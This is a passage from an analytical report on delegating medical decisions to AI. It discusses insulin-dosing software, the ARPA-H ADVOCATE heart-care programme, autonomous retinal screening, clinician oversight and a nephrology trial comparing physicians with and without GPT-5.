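The chronic disease result comes from *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). Basal insulin is a long-acting insulin that many people with type 2 diabetes inject once a day. Finding the right dose takes repeated small changes, but clinics often see these patients only every three to six months.

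The trial recruited adults at four Stanford primary care clinics who needed to start or adjust basal insulin. Of 330 people screened, 32 completed enrolment, 16 in each group, and the researchers followed them for eight weeks. Every patient received an Amazon smart speaker. In the comparison group, clinicians adjusted insulin as usual, and the speaker only reminded patients to fill in a log. In the other group, patients spoke to the software for about two minutes a day, reporting their insulin use and blood glucose before breakfast. The software then told them what dose to take.

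Each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target glucose range and the instructions for changing the dose before the software could start. The software followed fixed rules drawn from professional guidelines, with emergency procedures for very low or very high glucose. Clinicians could see all the data as it came in, and they changed the settings once for 4 of the 16 patients. But nobody had to approve the software's daily instructions, which puts it at A3, bounded delegated action.

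| Outcome over eight weeks | Software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached glucose control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose (mg/dL) | −45.9 | +23.0 |
| Episodes of non-severe low glucose | 11 | 10 |

The median for usual care is "more than 56 days" because fewer than half of those patients reached the optimal dose before the trial ended. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, so extra appointments don't explain the software's result.

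Neither group had an episode of severe low or high glucose, and the software handled all 11 milder lows by reducing the dose. This is reassuring, but 16 patients are far too few to establish safety. If one patient in ten would have a severe low within eight weeks, a group of 16 would still have none about 18% of the time.

Nayak and colleagues list other weaknesses. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and a gap in a log might mean a missed injection or just a missed entry. Glucose got worse in the comparison group, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Eight weeks was too short to measure control with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over about three months.

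The trial is good evidence that adjusting doses frequently under a clinician's protocol works better than adjusting them infrequently at appointments, but weak evidence that AI has better judgment than a physician. Nayak and colleagues state that they didn't design the technology to decide the doses independently. The AI handled the conversation, and fixed rules determined the doses. A nurse who telephoned every few days and applied the same rules might have done equally well, but the trial had no such group.

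The result also doesn't fit the *JAMA* argument well, because the argument's first step is about generative AI and the software contained no LLM. The trial was also published a month before the period that Emanuel and Baker-Butler searched. Extending the result beyond protocol-based dosing would require showing that software can choose the protocol, or recognise when a patient shouldn't be on one. For instance, a patient whose kidneys are failing may need less insulin because the kidneys help clear it from the blood.

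The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of an insulin dose calculator for type 1 diabetes that adapted its advice by learning from past cases. Among 33 patients, it kept glucose in range no better than a fixed calculator. Patients accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the fixed calculator's, so distrust may have hidden some benefit.

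### Whether medicine is more than its tasks

Whyte granted that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but replied that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Wachter makes the same objection with what he calls the doorman fallacy. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains that people expected automatic doors to eliminate doormen, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Physicians likewise do more than diagnose and prescribe. They also break bad news, for example.

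Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that physicians, unlike doormen, make mistakes that cause deaths. They cite estimates that US physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15–35% of older people living at home receive drugs considered unsuitable for their age. By their argument, keeping physicians for their other contributions would therefore lead to more deaths. This reply works only if AI would make fewer serious mistakes with the same patients, which the critics dispute. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often physicians misdiagnose patients.

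The oncologist Vinay Prasad gives a different answer. He accepts that patients need human company but asks whether a specialist has to provide it. He imagines that Emanuel and colleagues would prefer AI plus a local nurse with a good bedside manner who visits the patient at home. This arrangement would keep the human relationship but remove the physician's approval of each decision.

Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant, defends clinical intuition in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. In a neurological intensive care unit, she several times acted on a feeling that something was wrong even though every measurement was stable, and she believes this changed the outcome. Such cases are worth taking seriously, but they are hard to weigh without knowing how often a similar feeling was wrong.

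### The authors' commercial interests

Three of the four have business interests in health care or AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which uses AI to provide primary care online. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. It reports no such interest for Baker-Butler, whom it describes as Emanuel's research assistant.

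In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics*, Sharma, a primary care physician at UCSF, stresses the direct financial incentive to promote autonomous AI and wonders whether this is the strongest possible conflict of interest. Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. If he is right, that is a reason to be more careful with the other essays too.

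The conflict matters most in the essay's choice of which studies to include and which to set aside as outdated, because readers have to take that choice on trust. It matters less for individual results, which anyone can check in the original papers. Curai's practice is also more cautious than the essay's forecast. According to TecnoAndroid, the company keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases.

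### When the alternative is no specialist

Another argument for autonomy requires only that AI be better than what the patient would otherwise get, which may be no care at all. This argument holds even if AI is no better than a specialist.

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, is the usual example. Physicians treat it with four classes of drugs, starting them and raising the doses over several months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other blood results. Atman Health (2026), a company developing software for this work, says that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three classes. It also cites an analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties.

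Suppose a cardiologist adjusts these drugs correctly 95% of the time and software does so 90% of the time. A patient who sees the cardiologist every month should stay with her, but one who lives three hours away and whose doses nobody has raised for a year might well do better with the software. This is true even if a cardiologist working with AI would be better than either alone, so the access argument does not depend on the second step of the *JAMA* argument.

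But "no care" is often the wrong comparison. People in a county without a cardiologist may see a family doctor, or a cardiologist in the next county. A health system could also pay nurses or pharmacists to adjust the drugs under a protocol, and software should be judged against that option too. A shortage of specialists also can't fully explain poor treatment. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist in charge of the government programme described below, says in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* that even patients who have a cardiologist often receive care he wouldn't want for his own family.

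Software can also do worse than no care at all. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm. Patients far from a hospital are least able to get help quickly. AI-only care also raises a question of fairness. In *A Giant Leap*, Wachter predicts that it will be medicine's "economy class", with physicians who use AI reserved for the best tier.

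### The ADVOCATE programme

The US government is funding work based on the access argument. In January 2026, ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, announced the ADVOCATE programme, which aims to produce the first AI agent for specialist care authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator of medical devices. The agent would provide round-the-clock care for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. It would read their records, arrange appointments, advise on diet and exercise, write and change prescriptions, support diagnosis, and call in a clinician when necessary.

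Warraich chose a narrow purpose partly for legal reasons. He told Fierce Healthcare, in *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. The FDA and ARPA-H will jointly work out what evidence the FDA needs for generative AI and how to monitor it after approval.

In September, ARPA-H named six teams, three months later than first planned. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build agents that deal with patients. Stanford University will build a supervisory agent to check them for unsafe recommendations, which Warraich considers the harder job. Duke University and the health care organisation Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in their clinics. Kaiser plans to run it first in "shadow mode", where its recommendations don't affect care, and to conduct randomised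 trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently.

The companies have 24 months from their awards to apply to the FDA, so the deadline falls around September 2028. The programme should last 39 months. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI* describes two 12-month stages of development and testing, then 15 months of large studies of outcomes, safety and cost, with ARPA-H dropping weaker teams along the way. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. ADVOCATE is still in development and has not yet produced evidence that autonomous heart care is safe or effective.

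At least two of the three patient-facing agents will depend heavily on fixed rules. Atman's LLM will talk to patients and interpret records, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria will make the decisions. Its chief executive, Rahul Patel, says an LLM can't be allowed to act alone "on reasoning nobody can examine". Updoc will check every action its agent proposes against approved protocols before carrying it out. These designs resemble the insulin software much more than the free-standing AI diagnostician in the *JAMA* essay.

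The American Heart Association supports the programme but doesn't regard AI as a replacement for cardiologists. Whyte welcomes better access to treatment, but told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious safety concerns. Whether ADVOCATE meets his condition depends on what counts as oversight. Cardiologists may write the rules and take over difficult cases, but the agent is meant to change a patient's drugs without waiting for their approval.

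## The case for delegating limited tasks

Supporters of limited delegation think a hospital should grant software autonomy one task at a time, based on evidence from the place where it will use the software, and should be able to withdraw that autonomy. For example, a hospital might let software order repeat blood tests but not stop a patient's medication, and withdraw permission to order the tests after a series of mistakes.

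Jia and colleagues observe that current arrangements leave every decision with clinicians, who either form their own view before seeing the AI's output or see it from the start. Either way, a clinician spends time on every case, including the easy ones. Jia and colleagues would instead sort cases by criteria fixed in advance. For example, a program might report the chest X-rays it rates as almost certainly normal and leave the rest to a radiologist, who would receive the AI's findings as advice.

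### Permissions and the evidence behind them

Liu and Liu propose two documents for managing this kind of delegation. An "automation scope of practice" records what the software may do and under what conditions, much as a legal scope of practice limits what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An "autonomy safety case" justifies that authority with evidence from the particular deployment and lists the remaining risks.

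The scope of practice for the rule that stops ibuprofen when creatinine rises would record the drug committee's conditions and the wards where they apply. The safety case might report how often the software on those wards stopped a drug that a pharmacist would have continued, and how quickly staff noticed. Good results from another hospital would not be enough, because its patients and staffing may differ. If the conditions behind the safety case do not hold, Liu and Liu want the hospital to withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For instance, a ward that lost its night pharmacist might go back to having a physician sign each cancellation.

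*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, by Liu, Liu and Hongxia Pan, explains how a hospital could draw up a scope of practice. Staff divide a workflow into tasks and give each a provisional tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easy the output is to verify, and how much it depends on a physician's knowledge of the patient. They then look for reasons to require closer review, such as irreversible harm or possible bias. Finally, they specify who may act on the output, who must approve it, and when to get a second opinion.

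| Tier | Example tasks | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, choice of treatment | Provide information or options only |
| 1 | Drafting a note, summarising earlier blood results | Prepare text for a clinician to check |
| 2 | Listing possible diagnoses, flagging drug doses that may not suit the kidneys | Suggest options that a clinician must accept, change or reject |
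| 3 | Scheduling routine follow-up, sorting stable outpatient referrals | Start predefined steps under the hospital's rules and audits |

A task moves to a more restrictive tier if the patient becomes unstable, data are missing, or the software is working outside the conditions it was validated for. Pan, Liu and Liu offer the assignments as examples for hospitals to adapt. Even so, their tier 3 is modest. The ibuprofen rule would probably belong in tier 2, where a clinician must approve any change.

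Neither paper shows that hospitals with these documents harm fewer patients, or how much work the documents create.

### The clinician as failsafe

In *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a physician's approval as an extra safeguard, as a cautious hospital might, moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They also argue that this approval can't serve as a failsafe for patients.

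Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The recommendation assumes that clinicians can care for patients while reliably catching the errors of complex systems whose workings they can't see. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this assumption fragile, because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention.

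In the main example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule, or lump, that she judges to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. The risk is considerable because nodules are so common. *The AI “goalkeeper”*, in Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, reports that they are found in up to half of people who have any neck imaging. Most are benign, and according to ENT & Audiology News, many thyroid cancers are indolent, so treating them can do more harm than leaving them alone.

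If the endocrinologist overrides the AI's flag, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and she may be liable for the delay.

A hypothetical example shows why an endocrinologist can't avoid the problem by being careful. Suppose endocrinologists see 1,000 nodules that look like benign cysts, and 10 are cancers. If the tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for nodules like these, it flags 9 of the cancers and 99 of the harmless nodules.

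| Response to the 108 flags | Unnecessary biopsies | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all of them | 99 | 1 |
| Override all of them | 0 | 10 |

An endocrinologist who overrides a flag would be right 11 times out of 12. But when she is wrong, the record will show that the AI flagged the case. If she accepts the flag and an unnecessary biopsy comes back clear, the patient is more likely to be relieved than to complain. She therefore has a reason to accept flags she doesn't believe. If she accepts them, her review removes few of the false alarms.

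This example does not support autonomy, because software acting alone on these flags would send all 108 people for a biopsy. Toro-Tobon and colleagues criticize everyone else for relying on the clinician to make the product safe, but they do not advocate removing her. If too much responsibility has moved to doctors, an obvious remedy is for developers to take more of it back, for example by establishing how often a "highly suspicious" flag is correct when the nodule looks like a cyst.

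Other critics of the failsafe disagree about what should replace it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a comment by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who would repair the clinician's role. They set four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. The physician with eighty orders to sign in ten minutes does not have enough time to meet the second condition.

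Nicholson Price, a law professor, is more willing to let medical AI work without constant clinician supervision. Michigan Law reports that he thinks clinicians are often unavailable to oversee AI, ineffective at it, or both. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he would for now give clinicians clear, limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that don't rely on constant supervision.

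### From camera to referral

Regulators have already evaluated systems for diabetic retinopathy in this way. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it is a leading cause of blindness in working-age people. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend.

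In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects the disease from photographs taken in a primary care clinic. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker, formerly IDx, is Digital Diagnostics. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how it works:

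1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each retina. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. An image-quality program checks the photographs within seconds and tells the operator if they need retaking.
3. If three attempts fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.
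4. Separate detectors search good images for signs of the disease, including tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another program combines their findings into a single result.

The software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. This category includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. If the photographs are never good enough, the software reports that instead.

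*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* explains that a patient with a positive result needs an eye specialist, and one with a negative result should be tested again in 12 months. The patient can learn the result before leaving the clinic. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* says the system also sends the result directly to the health record. No specialist looks at the photographs first, so a clinic that routinely refers every patient with a positive result is using the software at A3.

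### What the pivotal trial measured

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites in 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

Each participant also had a much more thorough examination, in which certified photographers took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina and scans measuring its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's results.

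The researchers could compare the two for 819 people:

| Software's result | Disease, according to the readers | No such disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. They corrected the specificity from a raw figure of 89.5% because, partway through the study, they had begun seeking out people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases.

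Sensitivity and specificity exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the formal statistical test only had to show that they were above 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target.

The software did best with the most dangerous disease. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs the readers graded as showing sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Most of the 25 people it missed therefore had less urgent disease.

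Missing data make the result a little less certain. Forty people had no complete grading from the readers. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software couldn't get good enough images from another 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease, so a clinic can't treat a failed test as reassuring.

IDx funded the trial, and at least one author lists the company as an affiliation. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the results until the end, which removes the most obvious way IDx could have influenced them.

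An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff, a less selected group of patients, and a tougher comparison. This is a good reason to require evidence from the setting where the software will be used. A hospital that relied on the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss 3 in 100 cases, but the trial suggests it would miss about 13.

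The company later paired a new version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate trial of this combination, also funded by the company, at eight primary care sites. The evidence for autonomy in this case applies to the combination of software, camera and clinic.

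The pivotal trial measured agreement with expert readers. It didn't follow patients to see whether they got treatment or kept their sight.

### What the software may not decide

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so it provides no evidence about using the software on patients with those symptoms. A specialist, not the software, examines referred patients and decides on any treatment.

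Sources describe even the system's limited role differently. According to the trial of clinic productivity, the system makes the medical diagnosis on its own, but the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as screening that identifies people for referral without providing a final diagnosis. In practice, only a positive result leads to another opinion, so a negative one is final until the next test.

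A negative result also doesn't mean the eyes are healthy. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only 5 of them. It flagged 13 of 26 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues did not design the trial to test detection of these diseases, and the numbers are small. But an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might have noticed the signs, so a clinic should tell patients which diseases the test isn't meant to detect.

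The manufacturer, not the clinician, accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. In the thyroid case, by contrast, the endocrinologist bears the legal risk of disagreeing with the product. Liability gives the manufacturer a financial reason to limit the software to uses supported by good evidence. The contract would not obviously help a patient whose clinic received a positive result and never arranged the appointment.

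### Uptake and follow-up

Other companies have followed. EyeArt received FDA clearance in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

Good figures on use are harder to find than figures on accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have LumineticsCore, but a count of clinics doesn't show how many patients they test. In the newsletter Penultimate, *who is responsible when the software acts* reports an ophthalmologist at UCSF as saying that such devices are rarely used. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with the manufacturer's figure. If use is low, a lack of payment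 can't be the whole explanation, because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, already pays for the test.

The best evidence that autonomous testing reaches more people comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. According to the 2026 paper *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share who completed screening to 100%. This is a strong result, but an on-the-spot camera makes the test easy to complete, and patients who test positive still have to get to a specialist.

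Follow-up can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs a specialist. If half of all patients attend a yearly specialist examination that misses nothing, the specialist finds 100 cases. If a primary care clinic instead tests everyone with software that has 87% sensitivity, it flags 174 of the 200. The specialist then sees 87 of them if half attend their referral, and 139 if 80% attend. A clinic that adopts the software without arranging appointments could therefore have fewer diseased patients seen by a specialist than a clinic without AI where half of all patients attend the yearly examination.

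Autonomy also removes a source of information about mistakes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician gives up any continual feedback. If only the AI reads the photographs, a clinic may not discover for years that its camera has deteriorated. A hospital that wants to be able to withdraw permission has to create its own check, for instance by sending a random sample of negative results to an ophthalmologist.

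### Why this task suited delegation

Retinal screening was a good candidate for delegation because the question is narrow and the photographs contain nearly all the information needed to answer it. Experts also had an established way of grading the disease, so the FDA could compare the software with something better than one doctor's opinion. In the thyroid example, by contrast, a biopsy may be the only way to settle the disagreement between the doctor and the machine.

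The consequences of an error are limited too. A false positive leads to an eye examination, which takes time and money but doesn't injure the patient. A false negative is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should have another test within a year. Patients' values matter little at this stage, because few people who agreed to the test would not want to know that they should see a specialist. They matter much more when the specialist proposes injections into the eye.

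The software can also detect poor photographs, a common reason for its own failure, and return those cases. Finally, many of these patients would otherwise not be examined. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists using a handheld instrument detected only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading standard. These results suggest that the software shouldn't be compared with a perfect examination, although they don't prove that it is better than ophthalmologists, because they come from separate studies.

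### How many decisions are like this?

Critics of delegation can accept the retinal example but reply that few specialist decisions resemble it. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an essay by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that, however accurate it becomes, AI can't weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. Pan, Liu and Liu also reserve final diagnosis and treatment decisions for physicians, at least for generative AI.

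Examples from nephrology support the objection. The 82-year-old's choice about dialysis has none of the features above, except perhaps a shortage of specialists, and no panel of readers could grade the answer. Sorting stable referrals or scheduling a repeat creatinine test is much more like retinal screening.

But even a few suitable tasks can involve many patients. More than 30 million people in the United States have diagnosed diabetes, and guidelines recommend yearly eye examinations for them. The objection is therefore strong against delegating most of a specialist's judgment, but weaker against delegating a routine task that takes up much of a specialist's week.

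Automated reporting of normal chest X-rays shares only some of the features of retinal screening. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes software from Oxipit that reports these X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' lists, while a person regularly audits a sample. Hardian is a consultancy and Oxipit is its client, so its praise for the product is weak evidence. A false negative is also harder to correct than in retinal screening, because a patient whose tumour the software misses has no second X-ray scheduled for the next year.

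The FDA cleared Updoc's insulin software in 2025. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* explains that clinicians set the targets and limits, and that the software can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Frequent glucose readings reveal a wrong dose within days, but severely low blood sugar can injure the patient before anyone corrects the dose.

Delegating tasks one by one also has a weakness, because individually safe steps can add up to unsafe care. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, imagine a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that reduces clotting and requires regular blood tests, and who is travelling when a test is due. An AI agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine, and closes the task. Each step may be acceptable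 under the clinic's protocol, but closing the task deletes the only reminder, and nobody notices that the postponed test never happens.

Liu and Liu propose that the hospital keep a ledger of unfinished obligations, each with a deadline and a named person responsible. The agent could not close an entry on its own. Its permissions would also narrow automatically while there was still time to correct the patient's care, for example if the blood test was overdue and nobody could reach her. They acknowledge that the thresholds for this still need clinical testing. The same ledger would suit retinal screening, where a positive result does not help patients who never get an appointment.

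## Whether a specialist with AI decides better than either alone

Retinal screening software does one narrow task without a specialist. For most specialist diagnoses, the usual plan is for the physician to see the software's answer before she decides. Supporters expect the two together to do better than either would alone, because a physician and a program often get different cases wrong.

Trials usually find that physicians diagnose better with an LLM than without one. But in the three trials described below that also tested the LLM by itself, physicians using the LLM did no better than the LLM alone. This matters for case approval because, if a physician's signature is required for accuracy, her review has to improve the software's answers.

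### The REFINe trial

The most relevant evidence in nephrology comes from REFINe, a trial run from Lille University Hospital in France. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) report it in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They randomly assigned 97 participants to diagnose difficult kidney cases with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. Three-quarters of the participants gave nephrology as their specialty, and about 90% were from France.

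NephJC's *REFINe-ing AI's Role in Nephrology Diagnosis* (2026), published by the online journal club, describes the trial's cases, which came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the journal *Kidney International*. The originals might have been in GPT-5's training data, so two nephrologists rewrote 245 of them, changing every sentence and number but keeping the clinical logic and the diagnosis. The researchers then drew ten at random for the trial. Rewriting makes a case harder to recognise, though a very unusual combination of findings could still identify it.

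According to *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, each participant read a case online and entered up to three possible diagnoses. Participants in the AI group then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answer once. The control group received no suggestions or reference materials. Nobody formally verified that participants had medical training, and they could stop before finishing all ten cases. Together they completed 556 evaluations.

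| Who answered | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|
| Control group | 37.2% |
| AI group, before seeing the suggestions | 25.4% |
| AI group, after seeing the suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The suggestions clearly improved accuracy, which was about 20 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group. The gap was similar when only the first-ranked diagnosis counted (51.5% against 33.0%). After adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were 2.8 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.2). Participants in the AI group completed fewer cases on average, about five each against six or seven in the control group. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because the estimated benefit was larger among participants who completed all ten.

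Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group scored 12 points lower than the control group, although random assignment should have made the two about equally good. The AI group had somewhat less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), and chance may have played a part. Its participants may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew they would see GPT-5's. The improvement within the AI group, from 25.4% to 57.5%, therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, and the comparison with the control group is fairer.

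Even with this improvement, the AI group's final answers were right much less often than GPT-5's own. Explaining why requires a little algebra.

### When a pair beats both of its members

Suppose a physician and an AI each diagnose the same cases alone. Both are right in a share *a* of the cases, only the physician is right in a share *b*, only the AI is right in a share *c*, and both are wrong in the rest. The physician's accuracy is then *a* + *b*, and the AI's is *a* + *c*.

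Now the physician sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision. Where only the AI was right, she takes up its suggestion in a share *u* of the cases. Where only she was right, its wrong suggestion displaces her answer in a share *o*. If nothing changes in the other cases, the accuracy of the pair is

*a* + *b*(1 − *o*) + *cu*

The pair beats the AI if this is more than *a* + *c*, which simplifies to

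*b*(1 − *o*) > *c*(1 − *u*)

The left side is the share of cases in which she rightly kept her own answer, and the right side is the share in which she wrongly ignored the AI's. The pair beats the physician alone if *cu* is greater than *bo*, that is, if she gains more from good suggestions than she loses to bad ones.

For example, in 1,000 cases, the physician and the AI might both be right in 600, only the physician in 50, only the AI in 200, and neither in 150. The physician alone would get 650 right and the AI alone would get 800.

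| How she uses the suggestions | Right suggestions taken up (*u*) | Right answers displaced (*o*) | Pair's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptically | 50% | 10% | 745 |
| With good judgment | 90% | 10% | 825 |
| By accepting nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 785 |
| By accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 800 |

The specialist and the AI together can be more accurate than either alone only if she can tell good suggestions from bad ones. If she can't, she accepts both at the same rate, so *u* equals *o*. Their combined accuracy is then a weighted average of hers and the AI's, which can't exceed the higher of the two. Telling her to change how much she trusts the AI only changes the weights.

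The condition also expresses the *JAMA* argument that physicians will eventually make AI's decisions worse. As the AI improves, *b* shrinks, and the specialist has to accept a larger share of its good suggestions for the pair to keep outperforming the AI alone.

### Why the physicians in REFINe fell short of GPT-5

Bentegeac and colleagues report that GPT-5 was right in 178 evaluations where the physician's first answer was wrong, and that physicians then corrected 85 of those answers. They also report one case in which a physician abandoned a right answer after a wrong suggestion. The other figures in this table follow from their percentages.

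| First answer | GPT-5's suggestion | Evaluations | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 178 | 85 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Right | Right or wrong | 68 | 67 |
| Total | | 268 | 154 |

Uptake (*u*) was therefore 48%, and physicians left 93 correct suggestions unused. To outperform GPT-5 alone, they would have needed more than 93 cases in which they kept a correct answer despite a wrong suggestion. Only 68 of their first answers were correct, so the pair would have scored lower than GPT-5 alone even if all 68 had come with a wrong suggestion.

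The size of the gap is less certain than the figures of 57.5% and 77.1% suggest. GPT-5 was right in 178 of the 200 evaluations that physicians first got wrong, or 89%. If it was right in only 77.1% of all 268 evaluations, it was wrong in more than half of the 68 that physicians got right, which would be strange. A likelier explanation is that the 77.1% describes all 245 rewritten cases, since 189 of 245 is 77.1%. GPT-5's accuracy on the ten cases in the trial could have been anywhere from 66% to 91%, so the true gap may be considerably larger than 20 points.

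### Were errors caused by the AI rare?

Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that AI-induced errors were rare, because only 1 of 69 initially right answers (reported as 1.5%) became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Such errors were rare as a share of all evaluations, but the figure is weak evidence that physicians can resist bad advice.

The denominator of 69 seems to include all the right first answers, many of which GPT-5 presumably agreed with. A measure of resistance to wrong suggestions should include only the right first answers after which the physician received a wrong suggestion. The percentages imply that 68 first answers were right in total, one fewer than the denominator. One in 68 also rounds to 1.5%, while one in 69 rounds to 1.4%.

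The article doesn't give the number that matters, but it is possible to try different values.

| Right first answers followed by a wrong suggestion | Share displaced (*o*) | Uptake needed for the pair to beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 1.5% | 62% |
| 39, if GPT-5 was right in 77.1% of evaluations | 2.6% | 79% |
| 8, if it was wrong about as often as when physicians were wrong | 12.5% | 96% |

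The last row seems the most plausible. One lost answer out of eight would not be rare, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. In every row, the uptake needed is well above the 48% physicians achieved.

The format also protected physicians from this kind of error, because they could list three diagnoses and so add GPT-5's suggestion without dropping their own. In a clinic, a physician can also list several diagnoses but usually has to choose one treatment to start. Trials that deliberately give physicians wrong advice test their resistance to it better than REFINe, in which wrong suggestions were probably uncommon.

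Bentegeac and colleagues see physicians' failure to adopt correct suggestions as the bigger problem, and their data support this view. They suggest better interfaces and training in using AI. Training would help only if it taught physicians to recognise when GPT-5 is right, because physicians who simply accepted more of its suggestions would at best match GPT-5 alone.

### The same cases with two designs

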